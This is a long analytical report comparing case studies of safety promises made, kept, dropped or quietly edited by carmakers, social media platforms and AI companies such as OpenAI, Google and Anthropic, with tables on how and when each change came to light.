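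Toyota ended its plan openly, about two years before the first cars were due. It gave its reasons in a public letter, which the press reported at once. Like Luminar's filing, the letter was not written for car buyers, but this mattered less because no American customer had yet bought a car with the promised radio. Toyota also had little to gain from silence. It wanted the commission to protect the frequencies, and by halting publicly, it showed the commission what would happen if they were not protected.

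### A promise that carmakers kept

In March 2016 twenty carmakers, which together sold nearly all new cars in the United States, agreed to make automatic emergency braking standard. The system uses cameras, radar or both to detect an obstacle ahead, and brakes if the driver doesn't. Their agreement was with the federal road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund. The carmakers promised to fit the system to at least 95% of their lighter vehicles by the production year that began in September 2022. They had three more years for heavier pickups and vans.

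The agreement set a minimum level of performance, so a company could not meet it with a system that only sounded a warning. Each year the companies reported what share of their vehicles had the system, and the regulator and the institute published the figures for each company, so anyone could see which ones were behind while they could still catch up. After the first production year covered by the target, the institute reported that all twenty companies had met it for lighter vehicles.

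Carmakers had reasons beyond the yearly table to keep the agreement. The institute also made emergency braking a condition of its top safety awards, which carmakers use in advertising. The parts were becoming cheaper, and many companies already sold the system as an option. The regulator could have imposed a rule if the agreement had failed. Consumer groups had wanted a binding rule from the start and objected that nobody could enforce a voluntary agreement. They also had a point that the agreement set a modest minimum performance. The rule that the regulator issued in 2024 required cars to avoid collisions at much higher speeds and to detect pedestrians in the dark.

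### The rear-seat reminder

Carmakers made a similar agreement in September 2019, this time to prevent the deaths of children left in hot cars. Through their trade associations, twenty companies promised to fit nearly all of their new cars with a rear-seat reminder by the 2025 model year. The car would at least sound an alert and display a message when the driver switched off the engine. Many of these systems remind the driver if someone opened a rear door before the trip, without detecting whether a child is in the car.

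Both agreements involved twenty companies and a similar kind of deadline, but the public could follow the one on emergency braking more easily because the insurance institute's yearly table covered braking and not reminders. A parent can look up whether a particular model has a reminder, but finding out whether all twenty companies met the deadline means checking every model each of them sold. Without that check, it is unclear whether the companies kept their promise on reminders, even though they kept the one on braking.

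In 2021 Congress gave the road-safety regulator two years to issue a rule requiring rear-seat reminders, but the regulator missed the deadline. The delay meant relying for longer on a pledge that might have been only a stopgap.

### Comparing the cases

| Promise | Date and measure | What made it costly | Tracking | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo's lidar as standard | Every EX90 from launch | An expensive part from one struggling supplier | Anyone could see the sensor | Kept at first, then withdrawn; the supplier disclosed the change first |
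| Volvo's lidar functions | No date; "up to 20 per cent" | Difficult software | None from outside | Undelivered for about two years, then openly ended |
| General Motors' airbags | About 100,000 cars a year | A new device with few buyers | Sales figures and public hearings | Ended openly, amid dispute over the reason |
| Toyota's vehicle radio | Launch in 2021 | Little use unless rivals joined | A public regulatory process | Withdrawn openly before launch |
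| Emergency braking | 95% of lighter vehicles from September 2022 | Parts were getting cheaper | Yearly public figures for each company | Kept |
| Rear-seat reminders | Nearly all cars by model year 2025 | Low; often uses existing door sensors | No matching yearly table from the institute | Not established for every company |

Toyota and Volvo both dropped specific promises. Toyota had named a year, and Volvo had said that every EX90 would have the lidar sensor. Cost and dependence on others seem to have mattered more than how specific the promises were. Toyota's date did make it easier to tell what had happened, because the company would have had to explain itself in 2021 if it had said nothing before. Volvo had set no deadline for its lidar functions, so it could leave them pending.

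Visibility also seems to have affected how each promise ended. Volvo could hardly have removed the sensor bump from the roof without anyone noticing, and it told customers before the change was due to take effect. It took much longer to tell owners that the software was never coming. Volvo was therefore more open about the part of the promise that outsiders could check. Comparing these two parts is more informative than comparing Volvo with Toyota, because the company, the supplier and most of the circumstances were the same. The parts still differed in other ways, however. Volvo may have kept hoping to finish the software long after it had given up on the sensor for new cars.

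### What case reports can establish

Case reports are useful for establishing the order of events. The dates in the Volvo case show that the company decided to make lidar optional before the supply dispute it later cited, which a count of dropped promises would not have shown. Case reports can also disprove sweeping claims. A single dropped promise with a date shows that a date alone does not guarantee that a company will follow through, and the braking agreement shows that companies sometimes keep voluntary promises that no court could have enforced.

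These case reports give weaker evidence of the companies' motives. Volvo and Luminar gave their explanations during a dispute over money, and General Motors was resisting a rule when it reported that customers did not want airbags. These statements may be true, but they need support from internal records of the time.

Case reports can also show who noticed a change and how much that depended on luck. Luminar had to make disclosures to its investors (a later section covers the law), was short of cash, and had Volvo as its largest customer. A private supplier, or a healthy one with many customers, might have disclosed nothing. Owners would then have learned of the change from Volvo's support page in November, and reporters might never have covered the weeks before it.

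Because of detection bias, case reports cannot show how often carmakers drop safety promises. The cases here were also chosen because their outcomes are known and varied, so the share marked "Kept" in the table, one in six, can't be used to estimate the rate for the industry. Comparing so few cases also can't separate causes that occur together. The emergency braking agreement had yearly tracking, falling costs and a regulator in the background, and it might have survived without one of them. Separating their effects would require comparing many promises, both kept and dropped, that companies made under similar conditions, some tracked and some not.

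## Case reports from social media and phone platforms

An app company can remove a safeguard from millions of phones in an afternoon, whereas a carmaker that drops a sensor has to build different cars. The app company can also show each user something different, so a user who notices a missing warning can't easily tell whether it has been removed for everyone.

### Facebook's political groups

Before the 2020 US presidential election, Facebook was under pressure to stop steering people toward extremist groups. Its researchers had found in 2016 that 64% of people who joined such groups did so because Facebook had recommended them. On 28 October 2020, Mark Zuckerberg told a Senate committee that Facebook no longer recommended political groups, as Senator Markey's office recounts in *Senator Markey Demands Answers from Facebook* (2021). The company repeated the promise in a blog post on 11 January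 2021, days after the Capitol riot.

Facebook published no data on which groups it suggested to whom, so outsiders had no direct way to check. The Markup, a non-profit newsroom that investigates technology, built a panel of paid volunteers called Citizen Browser. The Markup's *How We Built a Facebook Inspector* (2021) explains the method:

1. A survey company invited a nationally representative sample of American adults. They had to use Facebook and own a desktop or laptop computer with the Chrome browser. About 95% of the people it approached never completed registration, many because they did not trust an outside program on their computer.
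2. Each panelist answered questions about age, race, education and politics, installed an app, and signed in to Facebook through a browser that the app controlled.
3. Between one and three times a day, the app opened four Facebook pages in the background, including the home feed and the page of suggested groups, and saved what it found.
4. Software removed names, comments, photos and other identifying details before anyone at The Markup saw the data. It deleted the raw files after a month.
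5. Reporters counted how many panelists had received each suggestion. To decide whether a group was political, they read its name, description and rules, and its recent posts if they could get in.

On 19 January 2021, The Markup's *Facebook Said It Would Stop Pushing Users to Join Partisan Political Groups* reported that of the 100 groups Facebook had suggested most often to the panel of more than 1,900 people in December, 12 were political. Among the 508 panelists who had voted for Donald Trump, almost a quarter of the top 100 were political, as were half of the top ten. The share of the top 100 was 15% for the 1,214 Biden voters, and the 115 people who had not voted got no political suggestions. Facebook had suggested one group to 19% of the Trump voters, and its administrator had posted an event called "#StormTheCapitol" a week before the riot.

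The panel was older and better educated than the country, and only 28% of its members had voted for Trump, who won about 47% of the vote. Because Trump voters received more of these suggestions, a balanced panel would probably have found more than 12 political groups. Even an unrepresentative sample can disprove Facebook's claim that the recommendations had stopped.

Facebook first replied that it had a clear policy and was investigating. In February it told Senator Ed Markey that "technical issues" were to blame. A fuller explanation came out that October, when The Markup obtained internal records that a former employee, Frances Haugen, had given to Congress. According to The Markup's *Leaked Facebook Documents Reveal How Company Failed on Election Promise* (2021), Facebook updated its list of political groups continuously, but its recommendation systems sometimes took 24 to 48 hours to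 catch up. The larger fault was that Facebook identified political groups using only the previous seven days of content, so a group named after a candidate could be recommended again after a week without posts that the software judged political. This turnover, which Facebook's staff put at 12% of the list, caused almost 90% of the political recommendations they counted.

The explanation of "technical issues" was therefore only partly true, since somebody had chosen the seven-day window. But the records show a badly built filter and no secret decision to drop the pledge. They fit Vaughan's idea of structural secrecy fairly well. A Facebook team began investigating on the day the article ran, which suggests that nobody had been checking whether the company was keeping Zuckerberg's promise to Congress.

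Six days later, an employee marked the problem as "mitigated". On 27 January Zuckerberg promised investors that Facebook would permanently stop recommending political groups, and for a while both the panel and Facebook's own data showed that these recommendations had almost vanished. By June they had partly returned. The Markup's *After Repeatedly Promising Not to, Facebook Keeps Recommending Political Groups* (2021) reports that just under a third of 2,315 panelists had received at least one since the start of February. Facebook replied that the groups on The Markup's list, even if all were political, made up only 0.2% of the groups suggested to the panel, and that it had shown most of them to a single person.

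Both figures can be right, because Facebook had suggested more than 460,000 different groups to the panel, and 0.2% of those is about 900. The Markup had no January figure for the share of panelists affected, so the best comparison over time is the top 100, where the number of political groups fell from 12 to one. Facebook had largely repaired the safeguard but had not kept its promise to end the recommendations altogether. Digiday's *The Markup and Mozilla will track Facebook tracking its (opted-in) users* adds that Facebook later changed its code in a way that temporarily hampered the panel. Digiday gives no motive, and Facebook changes its code constantly.

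### Twitter's suicide-prevention prompt

The banner that Twitter removed in December 2022 was part of a feature called #ThereIsHelp. Twitter had launched the first #ThereIsHelp prompt about five years earlier, and some prompts ran in more than 30 countries. The company had described them as part of its responsibility to make sure people could find support when they needed it.

Dave and colleagues learned of the removal from two insiders, but there was also evidence of it outside the company. The prompts had linked to a web page run by AIDS United, a charity in Washington. The page got about 70 views a day until 18 December, then 14 in total over the next five days. An analyst who studied self-harm content on Twitter also saw the prompts disappear from searches that week. If Twitter removed the feature on or about 18 December, the public found out five days later. AIDS United and a Thai partner,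 iLaw, said the disappearance had surprised them.

Ella Irwin, Twitter's head of trust and safety, said the company was correcting outdated prompts and adjusting their size and relevance, and expected to restore them the following week. Musk later contradicted her by claiming that the feature was "still there". Eirliani Abdul Rahman, a former member of a Twitter advisory group, objected to Irwin's account because a company would normally keep the old version running while it prepared the new one. A redesign doesn't explain why people who searched for help in the meantime got none.

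The prompts for suicide and domestic violence came back the day after the report, sooner than Irwin had predicted. CTV News' *Twitter restores suicide prevention feature after Reuters report* notes that a search for "#HIV", which Twitter had previously listed as a trigger, still brought up no prompt. Musk tweeted, "Twitter doesn't prevent suicide." The prompts' quick return suggests that publicity caused it, though Twitter may already have been about to restore some of them.

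### Apple's image scanning

In August 2021 Apple announced that it would detect known images of child sexual abuse in iCloud Photos, its online photo storage. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) said the feature was "coming later this year". Before uploading a photo, the phone would convert it into a number that stayed the same if someone cropped the picture slightly or removed the colour. It would compare that number with a list derived from images that child-safety organisations had already identified, then attach an encrypted voucher recording the result, which neither the user nor Apple could read. Apple could open the vouchers for the matching images only if the account passed a set number of matches. An employee would then check the images, disable the account and report it to the American clearing house for such material. Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging an account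 at less than one in a trillion per year.

Security researchers, civil-liberties groups and some Apple employees objected to the scanning. In September Apple said it would take more time "over the coming months" to gather advice and improve the feature, but it gave no new date. On 13 December it released another part of the August plan, a feature that warned children about nude images in messages. That same week, Apple removed all mention of the scanning and the statement about the delay from its child-safety page.

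*Apple quietly removes all references to CSAM scanning* (2021) reports that Florian Schimanke, a reader of 9to5Mac, noticed the removal by comparing Apple's page with a copy that the Internet Archive had saved on Friday 10 December. The deletion was at most five days old when the press reported it. An update to MacRumors' *Apple Removes All References to Controversial CSAM Scanning Feature* (2021) quotes an Apple spokesman as saying that the plans had not changed since September. Ben Lovejoy of 9to5Mac had suggested that Apple could keep delaying until people got bored with asking, but he doubted that it could do so until the next major version of its phone software. When Apple released that version, iOS 16, in September 2022, it had still neither launched nor cancelled the scanning.

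Apple disclosed the cancellation in a statement to Wired in December 2022, on the day it announced several new security features for iCloud. Gizmodo's *Apple Officially Cancels Its Plans to Scan iCloud Photos* quotes Apple as saying that it had consulted experts and would invest in the message warnings instead. The withdrawal was public but easy to overlook. TidBITS, which has covered Apple for decades, admitted in *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo-Scanning* (2023) that its writer missed the news at the time.

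Apple fully explained its decision only after the Heat Initiative, a child-safety group, warned that it would start a public campaign within a week. Apple (2023) defended the decision in its reply of 31 August 2023. According to TidBITS's summary of the letter, Apple had concluded that scanning would give attackers new openings, could expand into other kinds of surveillance and might implicate innocent people. Critics had raised much the same objections two years earlier.

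People still disagree about whether Apple abandoned a safety feature or a dangerous one. EFF called the plan a backdoor into users' private lives and celebrated its end as a victory. Chloe Setter of the WeProtect Global Alliance had welcomed the plan in *Apple's fresh approach to child protection can be a game-changer* because it promised to find abuse images even on encrypted services, which had long been difficult. According to *West Virginia Attorney General Sues Apple*, the Attorney General's Office's February 2026 announcement of a lawsuit, Apple made 267 reports of abuse material in 2023, against 1.47 million from Google and more than 30.6 million from Meta. Such counts depend on how hard a company looks and what kind of service it runs. They are good evidence that Apple was finding very little, but not of how much material iCloud held or how much the scanning would have caught.

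Lawsuits against Apple have not brought the scanning back either. In July 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed two victims' lawsuit, saying that no law required companies to search for such images and that lawmakers would have to fix the problem (BNN Bloomberg, *Judge dismisses lawsuit against Apple over alleged child sexual abuse material*, 2026). West Virginia's case, which asks a court to order Apple to adopt effective detection, will continue in state court (Douglas, *Lawsuit Against Apple To Remain In State Court*, 2026).

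### Instagram's encrypted messages

9to5Google's *Meta is killing end-to-end encryption for Instagram DMs soon* reports that Meta alerted users to the change with a pop-up inside the app, in addition to editing a help page. The pop-up is further evidence that Meta withdrew the option openly. Several accounts describe the removal as a quiet edit to the help page, and they are right about the page itself. MacRumors' *PSA* (2026) says that Instagram "quietly updated" it in March, and Mozilla's *Tell Meta*, a petition against the change, also uses the word "quietly".

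Zuckerberg's broader promise of private messaging ended less clearly. Meta had promoted it under the slogan "the future is private", according to Euronews' *Instagram is dropping end-to-end encrypted chats. This is what is changing* (2026). WhatsApp has encrypted messages by default since 2016, so Meta kept part of the promise. Instagram added encryption only in 2023, and only as an option. Default encryption never arrived there, much like the software for Volvo's lidar, and the 2026 notice covered only the limited, optional version.

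Mozilla asked Meta to keep Instagram's encryption and make it the default, but Meta removed it. CADE's *Instagram ended support for encrypted chats in May 2026* reports that users could no longer send encrypted messages or make encrypted calls after 8 May. The change exposes people who relied on the encryption, but it also lets Meta search messages for the abuse material that Apple's system was meant to find. Counting both the end of Apple's scanning and the end of Instagram's encryption as losses for safety therefore requires an explanation, since many of the people who welcomed one opposed the other.

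### YouTube's hate-speech wording

In early April 2025, User Mag, a newsletter by the technology journalist Taylor Lorenz, reported that YouTube had deleted "gender identity and expression" from the list of protected groups in its hate-speech policy. YouTube had not announced the edit, which archived copies of the page date to between late January and early February.

YouTube said the deletion was routine copy-editing and that its rules and their enforcement had not changed. That is possible, because the list still included sex, gender and sexual orientation, and a moderator could treat an attack on transgender people as an attack based on gender. GLAAD, an LGBTQ advocacy group, considered the edit a serious retreat. The list defined which groups the policy protected, so by Zhu's standard the deletion narrowed the commitment unless "gender" already covered the deleted words, which YouTube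 could have stated on the page. YouTube does not publish hate-speech removal figures for each protected group, so its claim about enforcement is hard to check.

Some people think rules against hate speech about gender identity suppress legitimate argument, so they would not regard the words YouTube deleted as a safeguard. Meta gave a similar reason when it loosened its own rules in January 2025. It announced that it was lifting restrictions on subjects such as immigration and gender, but left out the most contentious details. Reporters found those the same day because Meta's policy pages show earlier versions with the changes marked. YouTube's page had no such record, and its edit went unreported for two months.

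A platform can also change its enforcement without changing its public wording. In June 2025 The New York Times reported that YouTube had told its moderators in December 2024 to leave up videos in the public interest even if as much as half of the content broke its rules, up from a quarter. Comparing versions of the public policy would not have revealed the change, which the newspaper learned of from internal training material.

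### Time to discovery and the effect of publicity

| Case | Time from change to first report | Who noticed | Did publicity restore it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's political groups | 12 weeks after Zuckerberg's testimony | Reporters with a paid panel | Mostly, within a week, but it partly failed again |
| Twitter's prompt | About five days | Two insiders; a partner's web traffic also showed it | Partly, by the next day |
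| Apple's deleted plan | Five days at most | A reader with an archived page | No; Apple said it was still planned, then cancelled it a year later |
| Instagram's encryption | None, as Meta gave notice in advance | Meta told users | No |
| YouTube's wording | About two months | A journalist with archived pages | No sign of it in the following weeks |

Because of detection bias, these delays are probably shorter than is typical. The visibility of the changes alone does not explain why the delays differ. Apple and YouTube both edited public web pages that the Internet Archive had copied, yet Apple's deletion came to light within days and YouTube's took two months. Apple's plan had been in the news since August, and people were watching the page to see what the company would do. Few had any reason to reread YouTube's list of protected groups. Watching was not enough to check Facebook's recommendations,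 so The Markup first had to build its own instrument.

Publicity was most effective at getting safeguards restored when the company still claimed to be keeping its promise. Facebook said it did not recommend political groups, and Twitter said its prompts were useful and would return, so each could restore the safeguard without reversing its position. Restoring these safeguards was also fairly easy. Apple and Meta had decided they no longer wanted the features, and YouTube denied it had weakened anything. Publicity had worked against Apple's feature from the start, because public criticism led the company to delay it.

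A restored safeguard can also fail again after attention fades. Political groups began to reappear in the panel's data within a few weeks of Facebook's repair, and Facebook did not announce the relapse. The Markup found it because its panel was still running in June.

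## Case reports from AI companies

Volunteer panels cannot measure compliance with most AI company pledges. Outsiders could usually work out what had happened to a pledge if there was something public to check, such as a web page, a tax form or a due date. Otherwise, they depended on staff who were willing to talk.

### Computing power for safety research

In July 2023 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced a team called Superalignment and gave it four years to work out how to control future AI systems more capable than any human. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led the team with the researcher Jan Leike. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute means time on the specialised chips that run AI models, which every team at an AI company wants more of.

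Kahn (2024) reported on 21 May, in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that the team promised this share had never received anything close to it. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told him that it got far less in the company's quarterly budgets, and that executives routinely refused its requests for extra capacity between budgets. OpenAI had disbanded the team of about 25 people a few days before the article appeared.

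OpenAI never set a schedule for providing the compute, so it is unclear whether it had broken its promise by then. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023, it would have owed the team 20 units by July 2027. At a steady 5 units a year, the team should have received a little over 4 units by the time OpenAI disbanded it. At 1 unit a year for three years and 17 in the last, it should have received less than 1. That the team had not received 20% after ten months therefore proves little. The refused requests and the decision to disband the team with more than three years to run are better evidence of a broken promise.

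daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety* summarises a later New Yorker investigation that put the team's share at 1–2% of compute. On the equal-instalments reading, that is less than half of what OpenAI owed by May 2024. But OpenAI was adding chips quickly, so 1–2% of its total in 2024 could have been a larger share of what it had in July 2023.

OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike publicly and wrote that safety work had to keep up with each new model. In the summer of 2024, after a group of US senators asked whether OpenAI would honour the pledge, Altman wrote that the company was committed to spending at least 20% of its computing resources on safety "across the entire company". He presented this as a restatement of the pledge. But the 2023 announcement had introduced the team and promised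 the compute in the same sentence, and people inside and outside OpenAI had understood the compute to be for that team's research. Under Altman's wording, routine work such as filtering ChatGPT's answers might count too. OpenAI has published no figures that would show whether it is keeping the pledge under either wording, and the original four-year period runs until July 2027.

OpenAI's spending on outside safety research is much easier to trace than the number of chips its internal team had, which nobody outside the company can look up. In December 2023, it announced $10 million in Superalignment grants, together with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. American charities have to list their larger grants in their annual tax returns, and OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 lists 14 grants under that name, worth $4.9 million in total. Carnegie Mellon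 and Berkeley received the most, at $950,000 each. The list may be incomplete, because OpenAI could have paid other grants through another part of the company. The listed grants were paid in the same year that the internal team closed.

### A tool for creators

On 7 May 2024 OpenAI announced Media Manager, a tool that would let artists and other copyright owners identify their works and choose whether OpenAI could train its models on them. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI is touting a new plan to protect creator works*, reported that it would come out "by 2025", but a TechCrunch passage quoted by Nieman Lab describes the date as a goal. OpenAI said the tool would protect others, though it would have protected their livelihoods rather than their physical safety.

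OpenAI said in August 2024 that its opt-out tool was still in development, then stopped mentioning it, according to PetaPixel's *OpenAI Fails to Deliver Opt-Out System for Photographers* (2025). TechCrunch found at the start of January 2025 that OpenAI had not released the tool. *OpenAI Failed to Deliver Opt-out Tool* (2025) quotes a former employee who told TechCrunch, "I don't remember anyone working on it."

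"By 2025" could mean before the year began or before it ended, but both dates have passed with no sign of a release. OpenAI did not delete or withdraw anything, so this is a lapsed promise. Reporters noticed almost at once because the announcement had included a date. The compute pledge, by contrast, had no milestones before its end date four years away.

The loss to creators may have been small. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns for AI companies to license the work they train on, had predicted that most creators would never hear of the tool, and that OpenAI would use it to defend training on everyone else's work. TechCrunch reported that the tool was meant to appease some of OpenAI's fiercest critics and might protect the company in copyright disputes. An announcement alone could appease critics for a while, much as software firms announce vaporware to keep rivals away.

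### OpenAI's governing documents

OpenAI began as a non-profit, and for years it told the US tax authority that the public could see its governing documents, financial statements and conflict-of-interest rules. Its tax form for 2021 has the line "Documents available upon request." The company submitted the form on 15 November 2022, according to an attached schedule, *Related Organizations and Unrelated Partnerships* (2022).

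In December 2023, WIRED asked OpenAI for documents that could have shown what powers its board had. The board had dismissed Altman a month earlier and then taken him back within days. OpenAI supplied only a narrow financial statement. Contxto's *OpenAI Reverses Transparency Pledge, Denies Access to Key Documents* (2024) reports that a spokesperson, Niko Felix, said the company had changed its policy in 2022, in line with industry standards. DailyAI accepts that few companies make such documents public, but points out that OpenAI had chosen its name to signal that it would be different.

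Felix's date and the tax form can both be right, since the form submitted in November 2022 described the previous year. But someone who read it that winter would have expected to get the documents, which makes this a simple case of decoupling. Later forms matched the practice. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023, which Altman signed ten months after WIRED's article, has the line "No documents available to the public except as required by law." The next year's form repeats it, and as of 2026 the most recent OpenAI return to have been examined closely still stated that policy. The public can now learn a good deal about how OpenAI is governed from an agreement the company signed with California's attorney general in October 2025, but a regulator obtained that agreement, and OpenAI did not reopen its files.

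### Google's late model card

In July 2023, Google and six other companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to report publicly on the abilities, limits and safety tests of new models. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits that commitment into seven parts that outsiders could look for, including whether a company reports its safety evaluations. In May 2024, Google also signed the Seoul commitments on safety frameworks.

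Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without a model card, and within days anyone could use it for free. TechCrunch pointed out the missing card in early April. Google executive Tulsee Doshi replied that the release was experimental and that the card would follow when the model became generally available. On 16 April, 22 days after the release, Google published a six-page card that outside experts found lacking in detail. It published a fuller one on 28 April.

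On 29 August, 60 members of the British Parliament accused Google of breaking its international promises, in an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI. They asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, and to set a timetable for its safety reports. Google answered that it stood by its testing and reporting. By its own definition, Google had published the model card early, since the model became generally available only in June. That distinction made no difference to people using the model in March, because the risks a model card describes are present from the first day of use.

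Google's practice has improved since the late model card. When it launched Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it published a model card and a separate report on the tests that its safety framework required. The complaint about the earlier lapse therefore does not fairly describe Google's practice going into 2026.

### Access for government testers

At the AI summit Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that governments and leading companies would work together to test new models before release. The published statement set out a shared intention but did not oblige any company to hand over a particular model by a particular date.

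Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the companies had not given Britain's new AI Safety Institute access before release, and that only Google DeepMind had come close to doing so. Its reporters relied on people familiar with the talks because neither the institute nor the companies published a list of who had access to what. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that testing before release was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. Companies also worried about having to satisfy a different tester in every country.

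Two months later Anthropic gave the institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its launch, and by the end of 2024 British and American government testers had published joint results on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Google reportedly took a step back by sharing Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute only after its release, but it did provide early access to Gemini 3 Pro. By 2026, access before major launches had become common among the leading developers, still by voluntary agreement. Recording the pledge as abandoned in April 2024 would have been a mistake, when the institute was five months old and the companies were still working out how to share unreleased models safely.

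### Google's weapons pledge

In June 2018 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published AI principles that listed applications the company would not pursue, including weapons and any surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Thousands of employees had protested that spring against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage.

Google deleted the whole list on 4 February 2025. Bloomberg noticed that a section on the page the week before was gone, and The Washington Post and WIRED also reported the change that day. James Manyika, a senior vice-president, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published a blog post the same day saying that the principles had been updated. They described a global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead it. But they did not say that the promise about weapons had gone, so in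 Zhu's terms the change was at best partially announced.

In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, which still rules some uses out. Google now judges each case, whereas the old list excluded weapons as a category. Some people think the change is an improvement because they want democratic governments to have the best available technology. Google has not restored the old pledge, and in December 2025 the US Department of Defense put Gemini on a new AI platform for its staff. Much of the work on such a platform is office work that the 2018 principles would also have allowed.

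### "Safely" in OpenAI's mission

The annual tax return that exposed OpenAI's change of policy on documents also includes a statement of its mission. OpenAI wrote in its return for 2023 that it would build general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In its return for 2024, released in November 2025, the mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a human's) "benefits all of humanity".

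Alnoor Ebrahim, a Tufts University professor who studies how non-profits answer to the public, noticed the difference while reading the form. He considers it a sign that OpenAI now ranks profit above safety. OpenAI completed its conversion to a more conventional business in October 2025, and investors who put in $6.6 billion the year before had made their funding conditional on such a change. Ebrahim also thinks that boards will be harder to hold to account for safety if the mission doesn't mention it.

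*OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that every earlier form contained the word "safely". *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) shows that this is wrong. Willison compared nine years of statements using software that tracks edits, and found that "safely" first appeared in the form for 2022, although OpenAI had written from the start about building "safe AI technology". He also found that in the form for 2018, OpenAI dropped a sentence about wanting to share its plans and capabilities openly, a deletion that fewer people had noticed.

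OpenAI had used nearly the same words as the shorter mission in its public charter since 2018, followed by a promise to try to build AI that was safe as well as beneficial. Gioino quotes the company's explanation that it rephrased the mission to serve the same goal. The form for 2024 still uses the old phrase "safely benefits humanity" further down, in the description of the year's achievements. OpenAI may therefore have only been bringing the tax form into line with the charter. However, it added "safely" to the form for 2022, four years after the charter, and removed it in a year when it was negotiating its own restructuring. The edit is good evidence that OpenAI removed a public statement that people could have held it to, but weak evidence that anyone at the company stopped doing safety work because of it.

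In 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, as the non-profit is now called, still uses the short version of its mission statement. Ebrahim notes that the restructuring terms include other protections, such as a safety committee that can halt a release.

### Anthropic's White House commitments

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made the same White House commitments as Google in July 2023 and tracked its progress on a web page. In early March 2025, The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' policies, reported that the commitments had disappeared from the page, which Anthropic had renamed the Transparency Hub. According to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025), the missing items included promises to share information about AI risks across the industry and to research bias. A separate commitment on AI-generated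 sexual images remained.

Clark replied on social media, "This isn't a change in substance and has caused some confusion". He said Anthropic still followed the commitments and was working on a fix. The company told TechCrunch it would add a section showing how its work matched the commitments. The hub later had a page on voluntary commitments that again listed those made to the White House. They seem to have been missing for weeks at most.

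The timing made people suspicious. Donald Trump had revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI in January, and several technology companies were removing language about diversity from their websites. But the voluntary commitments were separate from the order, and Wang and colleagues point out that nobody undid them when Trump revoked it. The companies had said they would follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. An accidental deletion during a redesign could explain what happened about as well as a political decision, and Anthropic's quick correction is some evidence for an accident. Even an accidental deletion makes a promise harder to check. When Wang and colleagues scored companies on these commitments, they had trouble finding evidence partly because companies often remove documents from their websites.

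### Did the promises lose their sponsors?

The compute pledge seems to fit only partly the idea that promises are dropped after their internal sponsors leave. Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023, lost his board seat when Altman returned, and never came back to work. Five of Kahn's sources said the team had more trouble getting chips after that, and that nobody left on the team had the standing to argue for its share. But one source said the shortages had existed from the beginning, four months before the vote. *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that Leike left within hours of Sutskever in mid-May 2024. Leike's own posts say his team had been struggling for compute for months by then, so the broken promise probably contributed to his leaving.

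The dates fit the other cases less well:

- **Governing documents:** OpenAI dates its change of policy to 2022. Three directors left in the first half of 2023, and the upheaval over Altman came that November, so all of these departures came too late to explain it.
- **Media Manager:** TechCrunch reported that a lawyer who had worked on the tool moved to a part-time role in October 2024. OpenAI had given its last update two months before, and the former employee's account suggests that little work had ever been done.
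- **OpenAI's mission:** Altman signed both the form that contained "safely" and the one that did not.
- **Google's weapons pledge:** Pichai was chief executive when Google made the promise and when Google deleted it. Many of the employees who had pressed for it had left by then, however, including leaders of its AI ethics team.
- **Anthropic's web page:** The founders who had made the commitments were still running the company.

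Sunak, the political sponsor of the pledge on government testing, lost office in July 2024, yet access improved afterwards. A sponsor's exit may therefore speed up a decline that has already begun, but it did not start most of these declines.

Rising costs and competition could explain more of the cases. Chips that OpenAI gave to long-term research were unavailable for products, and Google cited global competition when it revised its principles. *Also, Anthropic Removes a Core Safety Commitment*, a newsletter piece about Anthropic's 2026 changes to its safety framework, describes a vicious cycle in which each loosened commitment speeds up the race and gives rivals a reason to loosen theirs. But competition was intense throughout these years, so it can't explain why companies dropped these promises and kept others.

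### Who noticed

| Promise | What happened to it | What exposed it | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of compute | Undelivered when OpenAI disbanded the team | Insiders | Reworded; no public accounting |
| Media Manager | Lapsed | A missed public date; an insider explained why | No sign of release |
| Governing documents | Dropped in practice, later deleted from the form | A reporter's request, compared with tax filings | Closed unless the law requires otherwise |
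| Gemini 2.5 Pro's card | Late, then delivered | A visible absence at launch | Card published at launch for Gemini 3 Pro |
| Access for testers | Slow to start | Insiders | Common, but voluntary |
| Weapons pledge | Deleted, partially announced | Reporters who knew the earlier page | Not restored |
| "Safely" | Deleted | A required tax filing | Not restored |
| White House commitments | Deleted from a page | A watchdog that monitored the page | Listed again |

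The deletions came to light within days when someone was already watching the page, and after about three months when the change was in a tax form. The discovery of lapsed pledges depended more on whether the company had set a date for meeting them. When it had not and the work was internal, only insiders could report the shortfall, as with the compute pledge and the early trouble over testers.

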